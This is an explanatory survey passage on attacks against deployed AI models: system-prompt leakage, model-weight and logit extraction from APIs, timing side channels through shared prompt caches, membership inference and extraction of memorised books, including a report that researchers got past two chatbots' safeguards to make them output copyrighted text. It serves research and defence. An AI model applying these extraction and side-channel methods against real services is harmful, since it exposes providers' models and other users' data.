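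Some researchers try to do without probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs a prompt from text answers alone, but the attacker must have the model's weights. Companies such as DeepSeek publish weights for models they also offer online, so an attacker who has fingerprinted a product and found an open-weight model behind it may be able to download the weights.

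### How much harm does a leaked prompt do?

Many companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets, and some have gone to court over extracted prompts. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito explain that if a product consists of a publicly available model and some clever instructions, a competitor who has the instructions can largely reproduce it. People also buy and sell prompts on online marketplaces.

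OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to rely on a system prompt staying secret. Askell's post suggests that Anthropic saw little harm in people reading Claude 3's system prompt. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company can reasonably want to keep its prompt from competitors and still design its product on the assumption that they will get it.

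The harm from a leaked prompt depends mostly on what it contains. If the furniture shop's prompt only sets a friendly tone and explains the delivery schedule, a leak would be slightly embarrassing at worst. If it allows the assistant to approve any refund under $200 without a photo, a dishonest customer would learn to keep false claims below that amount. Leaking a database password would be far worse, because anyone who extracted it might be able to read every customer's records.

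The shop can prevent the worst of this without making the prompt harder to extract. It can store the password in the software that runs the lookup tool, so the model never receives it. It can also have the refund system check each claim against the customer's order and past refunds, so that knowing the $200 limit isn't enough to get the money. Neither change would stop a competitor from copying the assistant's style, but the competitor could learn much of that style by chatting with it.

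## What do probabilities and response times reveal about a model's internals?

A leaked system prompt shows how an operator set up a product but reveals little about the underlying model. Providers also try to keep the model's size, design and parameters private, but some of that information can leak through ordinary answers if the interface returns exact numbers with them. Researchers first showed this on models much simpler than a chatbot.

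In 2016, companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML let customers train predictive models on their own data, and some let a model's owner charge others for each prediction. A lender's model might take a few facts about an applicant and return "good risk" or "bad risk" with a probability. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a customer could use those probabilities to copy many such models, sometimes down to the exact parameters. MITRE's ATLAS calls this Extract AI Model. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* groups it with attacks on training data, because both extract private information through the interface.

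### Three unknowns and three answers

Logistic regression is the easiest model to copy. It multiplies each input, or feature, by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. With two features, the formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}$$

An attacker can undo the conversion by computing the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which equal the total $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns, the two weights and the bias, so three well-chosen inputs are enough to find them.

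| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $b = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 + b = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 + b = -2$ |

The bias is therefore −1 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now calculate the model's answer to any input without paying for a query. For the input (1, 1), the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

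An attacker needs $d + 1$ answers to copy a two-category logistic regression with $d$ features, no matter how much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues copied their own models of this kind with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

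Small neural networks needed more queries because their equations aren't linear. The team searched by computer for parameters that fitted the answers. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, they used 11,125 answers to build a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of questions. Each endpoint of the tree often has its own confidence score, so an attacker can use the score to recognise the endpoint. Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed a BigML tree with 26 endpoints in 1,150 queries by changing one feature at a time and watching for a different score.

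### When the service returns only a label

An attacker can still find where the label changes if the operator adopts the obvious defence of returning "good risk" or "bad risk" without the probability. In the example above, the label changes where the probability crosses 0.5, along the line $2x_1 - x_2 - 1 = 0$. An attacker who knows that (0, 0) is a bad risk and (1, 0) a good one can query the point halfway between them, then keep halving the gap between a "bad" point and a "good" one. Ten such queries locate the change at (0.5, 0) to within a thousandth. A similar search upwards from (1, 0) finds another change at (1, 1), and these two points determine the line.

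The attacker can then predict every label but not the probabilities. Weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of −2 would give the same labels as the real model.

Without probabilities, this kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average for the two-category models, roughly 50 times as many as the attack with probabilities. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, those queries cost only about 20 cents. Small neural networks were harder to copy from labels. An average of 108,200 queries produced copies that agreed with the originals on about 99% of the test data and 98% of random inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues weren't sure that a larger attack would cost less than paying for the predictions.

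### Recovering a neural network's weights

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats a model's weights as a secret key to be broken. The attacker chooses inputs whose outputs will expose the weights. The method applies to networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. This produces sharp corners in the network's output.

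Suppose a network has one input and computes $3 \times \max(0, 2x - 1)$. Its output is zero until $x$ reaches 0.5, then rises by 6 for every unit that $x$ increases. An attacker who sees exact outputs can find the corner at 0.5 and the slope after it. They can't distinguish this network from one that computes $6 \times \max(0, x - 0.5)$, because the two give the same output for every input, but either formula is an exact copy of the network's behavior. Researchers call such a copy functionally equivalent. In a network with several layers, the attacker has to find many corners and work out which neuron causes each one.

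Early attacks needed exact scores, but later ones work with labels alone. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues described what they called the first attack that could in theory recover a functionally equivalent network from labels. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) argued in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that the work of extracting a network grows only as a fixed power of its size, which would make larger networks feasible targets. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an exception in neurons that are almost always active. The attacker rarely finds the point where such a neuron switches off, and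 a single one can block the attack. Finding an input that makes it switch becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

Researchers are also trying to remove other assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) consider attackers who don't know how the network's layers are arranged. The second paper covers convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

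None of this had made it possible to copy a large language model's weights by 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. The attacks rely on tiny changes to the input, but a language model takes only whole tokens, and no token lies halfway between "sofa" and "chair". Language models also contain components that the attacks can't handle, return numbers with limited precision, and are at least thousands of times larger than any network anyone had extracted.

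### Why logits reveal a model's width

Carlini and colleagues therefore started at the other end of the model, with its last layer. Just before a language model produces its logits, it has reduced everything it has computed about the text so far to a list of $d$ numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

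$$z = W h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden vector, $W$ is the matrix and $z$ is the list of logits. The model's hidden size, or width, is $d$, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so all 32,000 logits depend on 4,096 numbers.

A tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows how this exposes $d$. Suppose the matrix makes the logit for "red" equal to the first hidden number and the logit for "blue" equal to the second. "Green" gets the sum of the two, and "grey" gets twice the first minus the second. Three prompts might then give these logits:

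| Token | Prompt 1, $h = (3, 1)$ | Prompt 2, $h = (1, 2)$ | Prompt 3, $h = (4, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| blue | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| green | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| grey | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The attacker sees the logits but not the hidden vectors. The third column is the sum of the first two, and every further prompt will also give some combination of those two columns. If the four logits could vary independently, the attacker would need four columns before any new one was certain to be a combination of the earlier ones. Here two columns are enough, so the width is 2. In general, all the model's logit vectors lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, and enough varied responses span that space.

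Log-probabilities can add one dimension to the attacker's count, making it three instead of two, because they equal the logits minus a constant that changes from one response to the next. The log-probabilities for "red" after the three prompts are about −2.42, −2.44 and −3.19, so the third is no longer the sum of the first two. It differs from that sum by 1.67, and the other three tokens are shifted by the same amount. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, removed this shift by subtracting each response's average from all its values.

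Computers round their numbers, so a new response is never an exact combination of earlier ones. Attackers therefore use a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the responses. The contributions drop sharply after the $d$th direction, where $d$ is the model's width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues could see the drop only after collecting slightly more than 2,048 responses. They tested six open models, and for five of them the estimated width was off by at most one. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768 but gave 757, because it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

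The same calculation recovers the matrix $W$, but not uniquely. Doubling every hidden number and halving every entry in $W$ would leave the model's logits unchanged. Changes to $W$ can cancel many other changes to the hidden numbers in the same way, so the attacker gets one of many equivalent versions of the matrix.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers set a logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to the logits of chosen tokens. Companies use this for ordinary purposes, such as stopping an assistant from using a particular word.

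Using the two features together, an attacker could raise the scores of four unlikely tokens until they appeared in the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. After subtracting the added amount, the attacker could see how far each of the four was from that first choice. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, 25,000 such requests gave one complete set of relative scores, and the attacker needed one set for each dimension of the model's width.

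The team tried this on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. Finding that ada, a small model, had a width of 1,024 cost about $1, and finding that babbage had a width of 2,048 cost about $2. OpenAI had never published these widths but confirmed they were right. Extracting the last layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, and the results were nearly identical to the real weights after allowing for the equivalent versions.

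Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting the models' last layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't extract them in order to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed these widths as well but asked the team not to publish them.

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same leak independently and did publish an estimate. They collected nearly 6,000 complete responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Model widths are often powers of two, and faulty responses can only push the count up, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096. Because most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, they also guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many for each token. Each step is plausible, but the second guess depends on the first, and OpenAI hasn't publicly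 confirmed the result.

The recovered layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B, one of the open models on which Carlini and colleagues tested their method, the last matrix has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's parameters. In LLaMA 65B, another open model they tested, it has about 262 million, or 0.4%. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequence of learning the last one. They thought the result mattered mainly because nobody had previously extracted any precise parameters from a commercial language model.

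Knowing the space of possible outputs does let attackers carry out some other attacks with fewer requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that getting a complete set of scores would then take about 800 requests instead of 25,000, using the same shortcut that made system prompts easier to reconstruct.

### A leak that customers can also use

Finlayson and colleagues preferred to think of the leak as a feature, because it lets customers check which model a company is running. Two models almost never share the same output space, so the space can serve as a signature. In one test, an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model matched that checkpoint's signature but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it.

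The signature can also show what kind of change a company has made to a model. If the scores for a prompt change but the output space stays the same, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the output space changes too, the company has probably updated the last layer.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a more specific signature. Many models rescale the hidden vector before the last layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer's matrix then stretches that sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse, so checking whether an output lies on it can help identify which model produced the output.

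Both signatures require the detailed scores that providers now hesitate to release. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a compromise in which providers release only the order of the most likely tokens. A complete ranking can still expose approximate parameters, but a ranking of just the top tokens, if it includes enough of them, can identify the model and still be too coarse to reconstruct its last layer.

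### How providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. In its 2024 paper, the team says only that the changes prevented the attack or made it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the extra cost of recovering scores without log-probabilities, and warned that this protection was weaker than it looked. An attacker can still recover the scores using the logit bias alone, as Morris and colleagues did when reconstructing prompts. Carlini and colleagues did this with good precision, using only about four queries per score.

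Providers have since restricted access further. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial APIs now return at most the log-probability of the token the model generated, and no longer accept a logit bias. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* also reports that access to token probabilities has become uncommon because of the security risk. Neither paper surveys providers one by one, so a particular API may still offer more.

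The restriction deprives honest customers of a way to control a model's wording and a measure of how likely each alternative was. Carlini and colleagues suggested some less restrictive options. A provider could replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, or forbid customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. It could also add fake dimensions to the last layer, which the team did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

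*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) builds on the 2024 attack and also recovers the constant that relative scores leave out. This gives a more complete version of the last layer, although still only one of many equivalent versions. The newer attack matters mainly for services that still offer a logit bias.

### Estimating a model's size from single probabilities

Ellis and colleagues studied what an attacker could learn from an interface that shows only the log-probability of each token the model outputs. Their method, NightVision, first estimates the model's width. To compare responses as in the four-token example, the attacker needs scores for the same tokens after many prompts, but the interface shows a token's score only when the model outputs that token.

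NightVision therefore uses strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, so that the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens. It also raises the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more common. It requests a next token many times for each prompt, keeps the tokens that appeared for most of the prompts, and fills a table with their scores. It then calculates the width in much the same way as before.

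The researchers tested this on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. On average, the estimated width was off by 23%. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve, but the worst estimates were off by 49–64%. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

These estimates took around 400 billion tokens for a typical target, which would cost $40,000 even at ten cents per million tokens, and leading models cost far more than that. NightVision needed between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. At the largest budget, the researchers took a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion in all. If each sample took a separate request, an attacker sending 1,000 a second would need more than seven months, which would give the provider plenty of time to notice.

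Removing the logit bias worked fairly well as a defence. Attackers who could once get a precise measurement for a few hundred dollars could now get only a rough estimate, at a price few of them could afford.

### Estimating depth from response times

NightVision also uses timing, which needs far fewer tokens. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce its first token. For very long prompts, most of that time goes on comparing tokens with one another, and the time grows roughly as

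$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

Here $L$ is the model's depth (number of layers), $d$ is its width, and $\ell$ is the length of the prompt. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the hardware and software, and the attacker estimates them by timing open models of known size.

Suppose a known model has 32 layers and takes 2 seconds to process a long prompt, after subtracting the fixed delay $\alpha$. An unknown model of the same width takes 3 seconds on the same equipment, so the formula gives an estimate of 48 layers. If the attacker had estimated the unknown model's width from single probabilities and got a figure 23% too low, the estimate would be about 62 layers. Errors in the width carry over into the depth, and then into the estimated total parameter count, which combines the two.

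For models with at least 3 billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues estimated the depth and parameter count with an average error of about 53% when they already knew the width accurately. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100%. They didn't test commercial APIs, where an attacker wouldn't know the hardware and other customers' requests could affect the response delay. For now, the method might distinguish a 7-billion-parameter model from a 70-billion-parameter one, but not reliably from one with 10 billion.

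Attackers can guess a model's size more cheaply using only its text output. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li in which the attacker asks a model obscure factual questions that it can't answer by reasoning. Larger models can store more facts, so the number of correct answers indicates size once the attacker has compared it with results from open models. However, the method can't separate width from depth.

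### What a fast answer reveals about other customers

Timing can also reveal something about other people's requests. Many providers use prompt caching, which saves the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt and reuses them if a later prompt begins with the same text. This works because most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the calculations for a shared beginning don't depend on what follows. Caching saves computation and gives customers faster answers.

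If customers share a cache, one of them can use response times to test whether another has recently sent a particular text. Suppose an employee at the furniture shop pastes a confidential 3,000-word recall notice into a chatbot and asks for a summary. A competitor who has obtained a draft could send the same notice to the same provider and measure how long the first token takes to arrive. An unusually fast response would suggest that somebody had already submitted the notice, but the competitor wouldn't learn who had sent it or what they had asked. If the chatbot put a system prompt before the notice, the competitor would also have to reproduce that prompt exactly, because the match has to start at the beginning of the input.

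Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked whether real providers had this problem. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt up to 25 times. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers measured the time to the first token and compared it with the time for new prompts.

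They collected 250 response times of each kind and used a statistical test to see whether the repeated beginnings got faster answers than chance could explain. They limited false alarms to one in 100 million. They first used a single account in both roles, then two accounts in the same organisation, then two in different organisations. One test cost at most $8.44 on the chat models they checked.

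In September and early October 2024 the team tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation.

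A provider could have a cache that the audit didn't detect. DeepSeek reported in its responses how much of each prompt came from its cache, but the team found no difference in speed. DeepSeek said it kept each user's cache separate, and the reported figures were consistent with that. The audit also detected no caching at Together AI, whose co-founder Liang worked on this study too.

With a strict enough threshold, an attacker could have identified some of the cached prompts with almost no false alarms. But accuracy fell towards chance when the prompts, or the parts they shared, were short. An attacker therefore had to know a long stretch of the text already, which makes the method more useful for checking a guess about a prompt than for discovering its contents.

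Gu and colleagues also considered whether an attacker could reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time, by trying each possible next token and looking for a faster answer, but they couldn't make this work. One wrong token ends the match, they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token, and every attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, which spoils later measurements. Other researchers had reconstructed prompts in a simulation, but it had no network delays, and they used some knowledge of the likely prompts and more than 200 measurements per token. An attack might be easier if the victim's prompt followed a known template and the attacker had to guess only a name or a number.

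The audit also produced evidence about the undisclosed design of OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. Embedding models have two main designs. In one, the calculations for each token use only that token and those before it, while in the other they use the whole text. Only the first design allows two prompts with different endings to share cached calculations. The audit detected this sharing, so the researchers concluded that OpenAI had used the first design.

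The team notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The team recommended giving each user a separate cache, which stops customers from testing for one another's prompts. This keeps most of the benefit of caching, since strangers rarely send long prompts that begin the same way.

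Separate caches don't hide the model's design, because a customer can run the same test on their own prompts. To prevent that, a provider would have to stop caching or delay the faster answers. With a delay, the provider would still save computation, but customers would lose the extra speed.

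## Can a user recover the data a model was trained on?

A model's training data can include private letters, medical notes and copyrighted books, and attackers can target it in different ways. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what a typical input looks like. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output passages of its training text. Attackers can also get files from stolen accounts or other customers' prompts from shared caches, but that is a separate problem because this material need not be in the training data.

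Membership in the training data can be sensitive even if the attacker learns nothing new from the record itself. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who shows that a neighbour's record was used also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

Model inversion works best on models that sort inputs into categories. The attacker picks a category and repeatedly adjusts an input to maximize the model's confidence in that category. If each category in a face-recognition model is one person, the result may resemble that person. If a category covers many people, it is more like a blend of them. Inverting the lender's model from the previous section would produce the applicant with the highest score, an extreme case who may never have existed. A chatbot has no fixed categories to invert, and the language-model inversion described earlier recovers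 a prompt, not training data.

### Membership inference through the loss

Shokri and colleagues made membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, widely known in 2017. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that their attacker trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target. Because the attacker chose the shadow models' training data, they can train another program to recognise how a model's outputs differ between records it trained on and records it didn't. They then apply that program to the target. The attack requires data similar to the target's training data, which an outsider may not have.

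Most tests for language models use the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that a text was among them. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is about 1.32. After training on that sentence, the model might give the tokens 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, which lowers the loss to about 0.62. In the simplest test, an attacker picks a threshold, perhaps 1, and classifies every text with a lower loss as training data.

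But loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A model may give a low loss to a common greeting without having trained on the letter it came from, and a high loss to a page of serial numbers it did train on. Better tests adjust for predictability, for example by subtracting the loss that another model gives the same text.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a researcher tries two tests on 1,000 texts from a model's training data (members) and 1,000 other texts (non-members). Test A flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so it classifies 60% of the texts correctly. Test B flags only 100 members and one non-member, so it classifies about 55% correctly. Test A is more accurate overall, but someone who wants to prove that a company used a particular letter should prefer test B, because 100 of the 101 texts it flags are members.

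The difference matters even more when members are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 letters are members, test A would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the letters it flags would be members. Test B would flag 100 members and 99 non-members.

Researchers therefore report the share of members a test catches (the true positive rate) when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members (a low false positive rate). Test B catches 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Many papers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Like accuracy, the AUC can obscure how well a test performs on the few cases where its scores are clearest.

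### Close to chance on large models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five loss-based tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Almost every AUC was below 0.6. Against the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, the plain loss test scored 0.513 on a mixture of all the training sources, and the best test scored 0.558. Code from GitHub was the exception, with scores up to about 0.72.

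The team's first explanation is that companies train language models on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it about once, so each document has little effect on the model. Earlier successes often involved models trained on a small dataset repeated more than ten times. Companies therefore have reason to be careful when they fine-tune a model on customer letters, since they may repeat a small private dataset many times.

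Text outside the training data also overlaps with text inside it. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia passages outside the training data also appeared in the training data. For the biomedical papers, the figure was 41%. When a passage consists largely of phrases from the training data, it is unclear what calling it "not in the training data" means. The tests also failed in the opposite direction. After the team changed a few tokens in a passage from the training data, the tests classified it as a non-member with high confidence, although most of the private information could still be there.

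### A stronger attack

Duan's results could mean either that the tests were too weak or that there was little to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using an attack called LiRA that requires far more computation. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack, they used 128 reference models built like the target, each trained on a random half of the same collection, so any given text was in the training data of about half the reference models.

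The attacker compares the target's loss on a text with the losses from both groups of reference models. If a loss like the target's is three times as common among the models trained with the text as among those trained without it, the score is 3 and the text is probably a member. A score of 1 is no evidence either way. Because every comparison concerns the same text, it doesn't matter whether that text is easy or hard to predict.

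LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from picking at random.

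The attack was more successful when a model was trained on the same data more than once. Against a small model that went through its data once, the attack had an AUC of 0.620. When the same model went through half as much data twice, the AUC rose to 0.744. Against another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The size of the dataset had a less regular effect. In single-pass training of one model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and fell below 0.7 for much smaller or larger datasets.

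These findings mostly support Duan's explanation. A stronger test identifies more of the training documents, but single-pass training on a huge dataset leaves only a faint trace of most of them.

Several other papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 without reference models. Hayes and colleagues attribute many of these results to flawed test sets, which used older articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members. A test can score well on such a set by detecting new names and events rather than membership.

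Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests do work if the attacker pools many documents. Suppose a test flags 55% of paragraphs from the training data and 50% of other paragraphs. The attacker learns almost nothing from testing one paragraph. But the test would flag about 550 of 1,000 independent paragraphs from the training data, compared with about 500 of 1,000 others, and chance alone would rarely produce that gap. A publisher could use this method to check whether a developer trained on its archive, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know whether the training data included one particular letter.

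### What an API customer can test

An ordinary customer can't run LiRA against a commercial model, because it requires training many similar models on similar data. Loss-based tests take less computation, but they need the probability of every token in a text the customer supplies, which most commercial APIs no longer return. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) therefore proposed a test that uses only the text a model writes.

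Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) developed the idea further in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. Their program gives the model the beginning of a passage, asks for the next word several times, and counts how often the answer is the real word or one with a similar meaning. It repeats this for each word and combines the results into an estimate of the model's loss on the passage. It then repeats the measurements with text known to be in the training data placed before the passage, and again with text known not to be. With ten samples per word, the three sets of measurements for a 30-word passage need about 900 samples.

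At a false positive rate of 5%, the test identified 22.1% of members for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.3% for GPT-5 Chat. Even the GPT-5 result would be weak evidence if only one candidate in 100 were a member, because about 88% of the candidates it flagged would be non-members. The test set started with 120 members and 120 non-members, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

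The result may also depend on dates, because the dataset, WikiMIA-25, seems to be a successor to WikiMIA, whose members and non-members come from different periods. Niu and colleagues found that on WikiMIA the score became useless when they put three of the seven example passages in each group into the wrong group. They took this as a sign that the test relies on a real contrast between members and non-members, but a test that measured only whether a passage resembled older or newer articles would probably fail in the same way. On Duan's benchmark, their test usually beat other text-only methods, but a test can do that without doing much better than chance.

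### When does a match count as memorised text?

Extraction can produce text the attacker didn't already have, whereas a membership test requires a candidate text. The attacker still has to show that the model didn't invent the extracted text or produce it by coincidence. Researchers usually require an exact or nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

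Length matters because a model can guess a short passage it has never trained on. As a rough illustration, suppose it has an even chance of guessing each next word. It would get five words in a row right about once in 32 attempts, but 37 words only about once in 137 billion. In 100 attempts, it would probably get the five words right at least once.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues carried out the best-known early extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used an unusual prompt to get round ChatGPT's normal behaviour and make it output training text. OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the team looked for exact matches of at least 50 tokens between ChatGPT's output and a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000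 characters. In later work that Cooper describes, Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public API and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles.

### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 older books from four commercial models. They gave each model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more without giving it any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the team bypassed their safeguards.

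The team counted only passages that matched the book almost word for word, in the right order, for at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost of asking for more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
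| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank them by safety. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than the team extracted.

As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training had ended. None of the models could continue even its opening, so the long matches in the older books are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

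Harry Potter was also unusually easy to recover. The team mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and in most of their experiments they still recovered 10% or less. They recovered more than 94% of each of four books from Claude: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. These percentages don't describe the newer models that all four companies have since released. The team notified the companies in September 2025 and found three months later that the method still worked on some of the systems.

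### The dispute over fine-tuning

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, claimed to recover much more text from models that customers had fine-tuned. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. They reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words.

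Cooper doesn't dispute the long passages but argues that the percentages are invalid. The models wrote 100 versions of each excerpt, and Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words between any version and any part of the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, and a capable model might rebuild some of the author's phrases from them. Liu and colleagues removed copied five-word sequences, but that doesn't catch words the model took from the summary and rearranged.

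Their own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests on other authors' books, average coverage was 48.54%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of more than 50 words, so these long matches covered roughly 3% of the average book. They covered much more of a few books. Long matches in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

Cooper wanted Liu and colleagues to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. The team instead compared the test books with unrelated books and the text generated for them, and found few chance matches. That comparison should catch common phrases, but probably not phrases that a book's own summary helped to produce. Cooper isn't neutral, having co-written the study by Ahmed and colleagues and developed a competing way to measure memorised books, but the objection about short matches is still convincing.

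This kind of fine-tuning is also a poor way to steal a book, because the attacker already needs a copy to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost at least $11,500, or more than $140 per book.

### Famous books and private records

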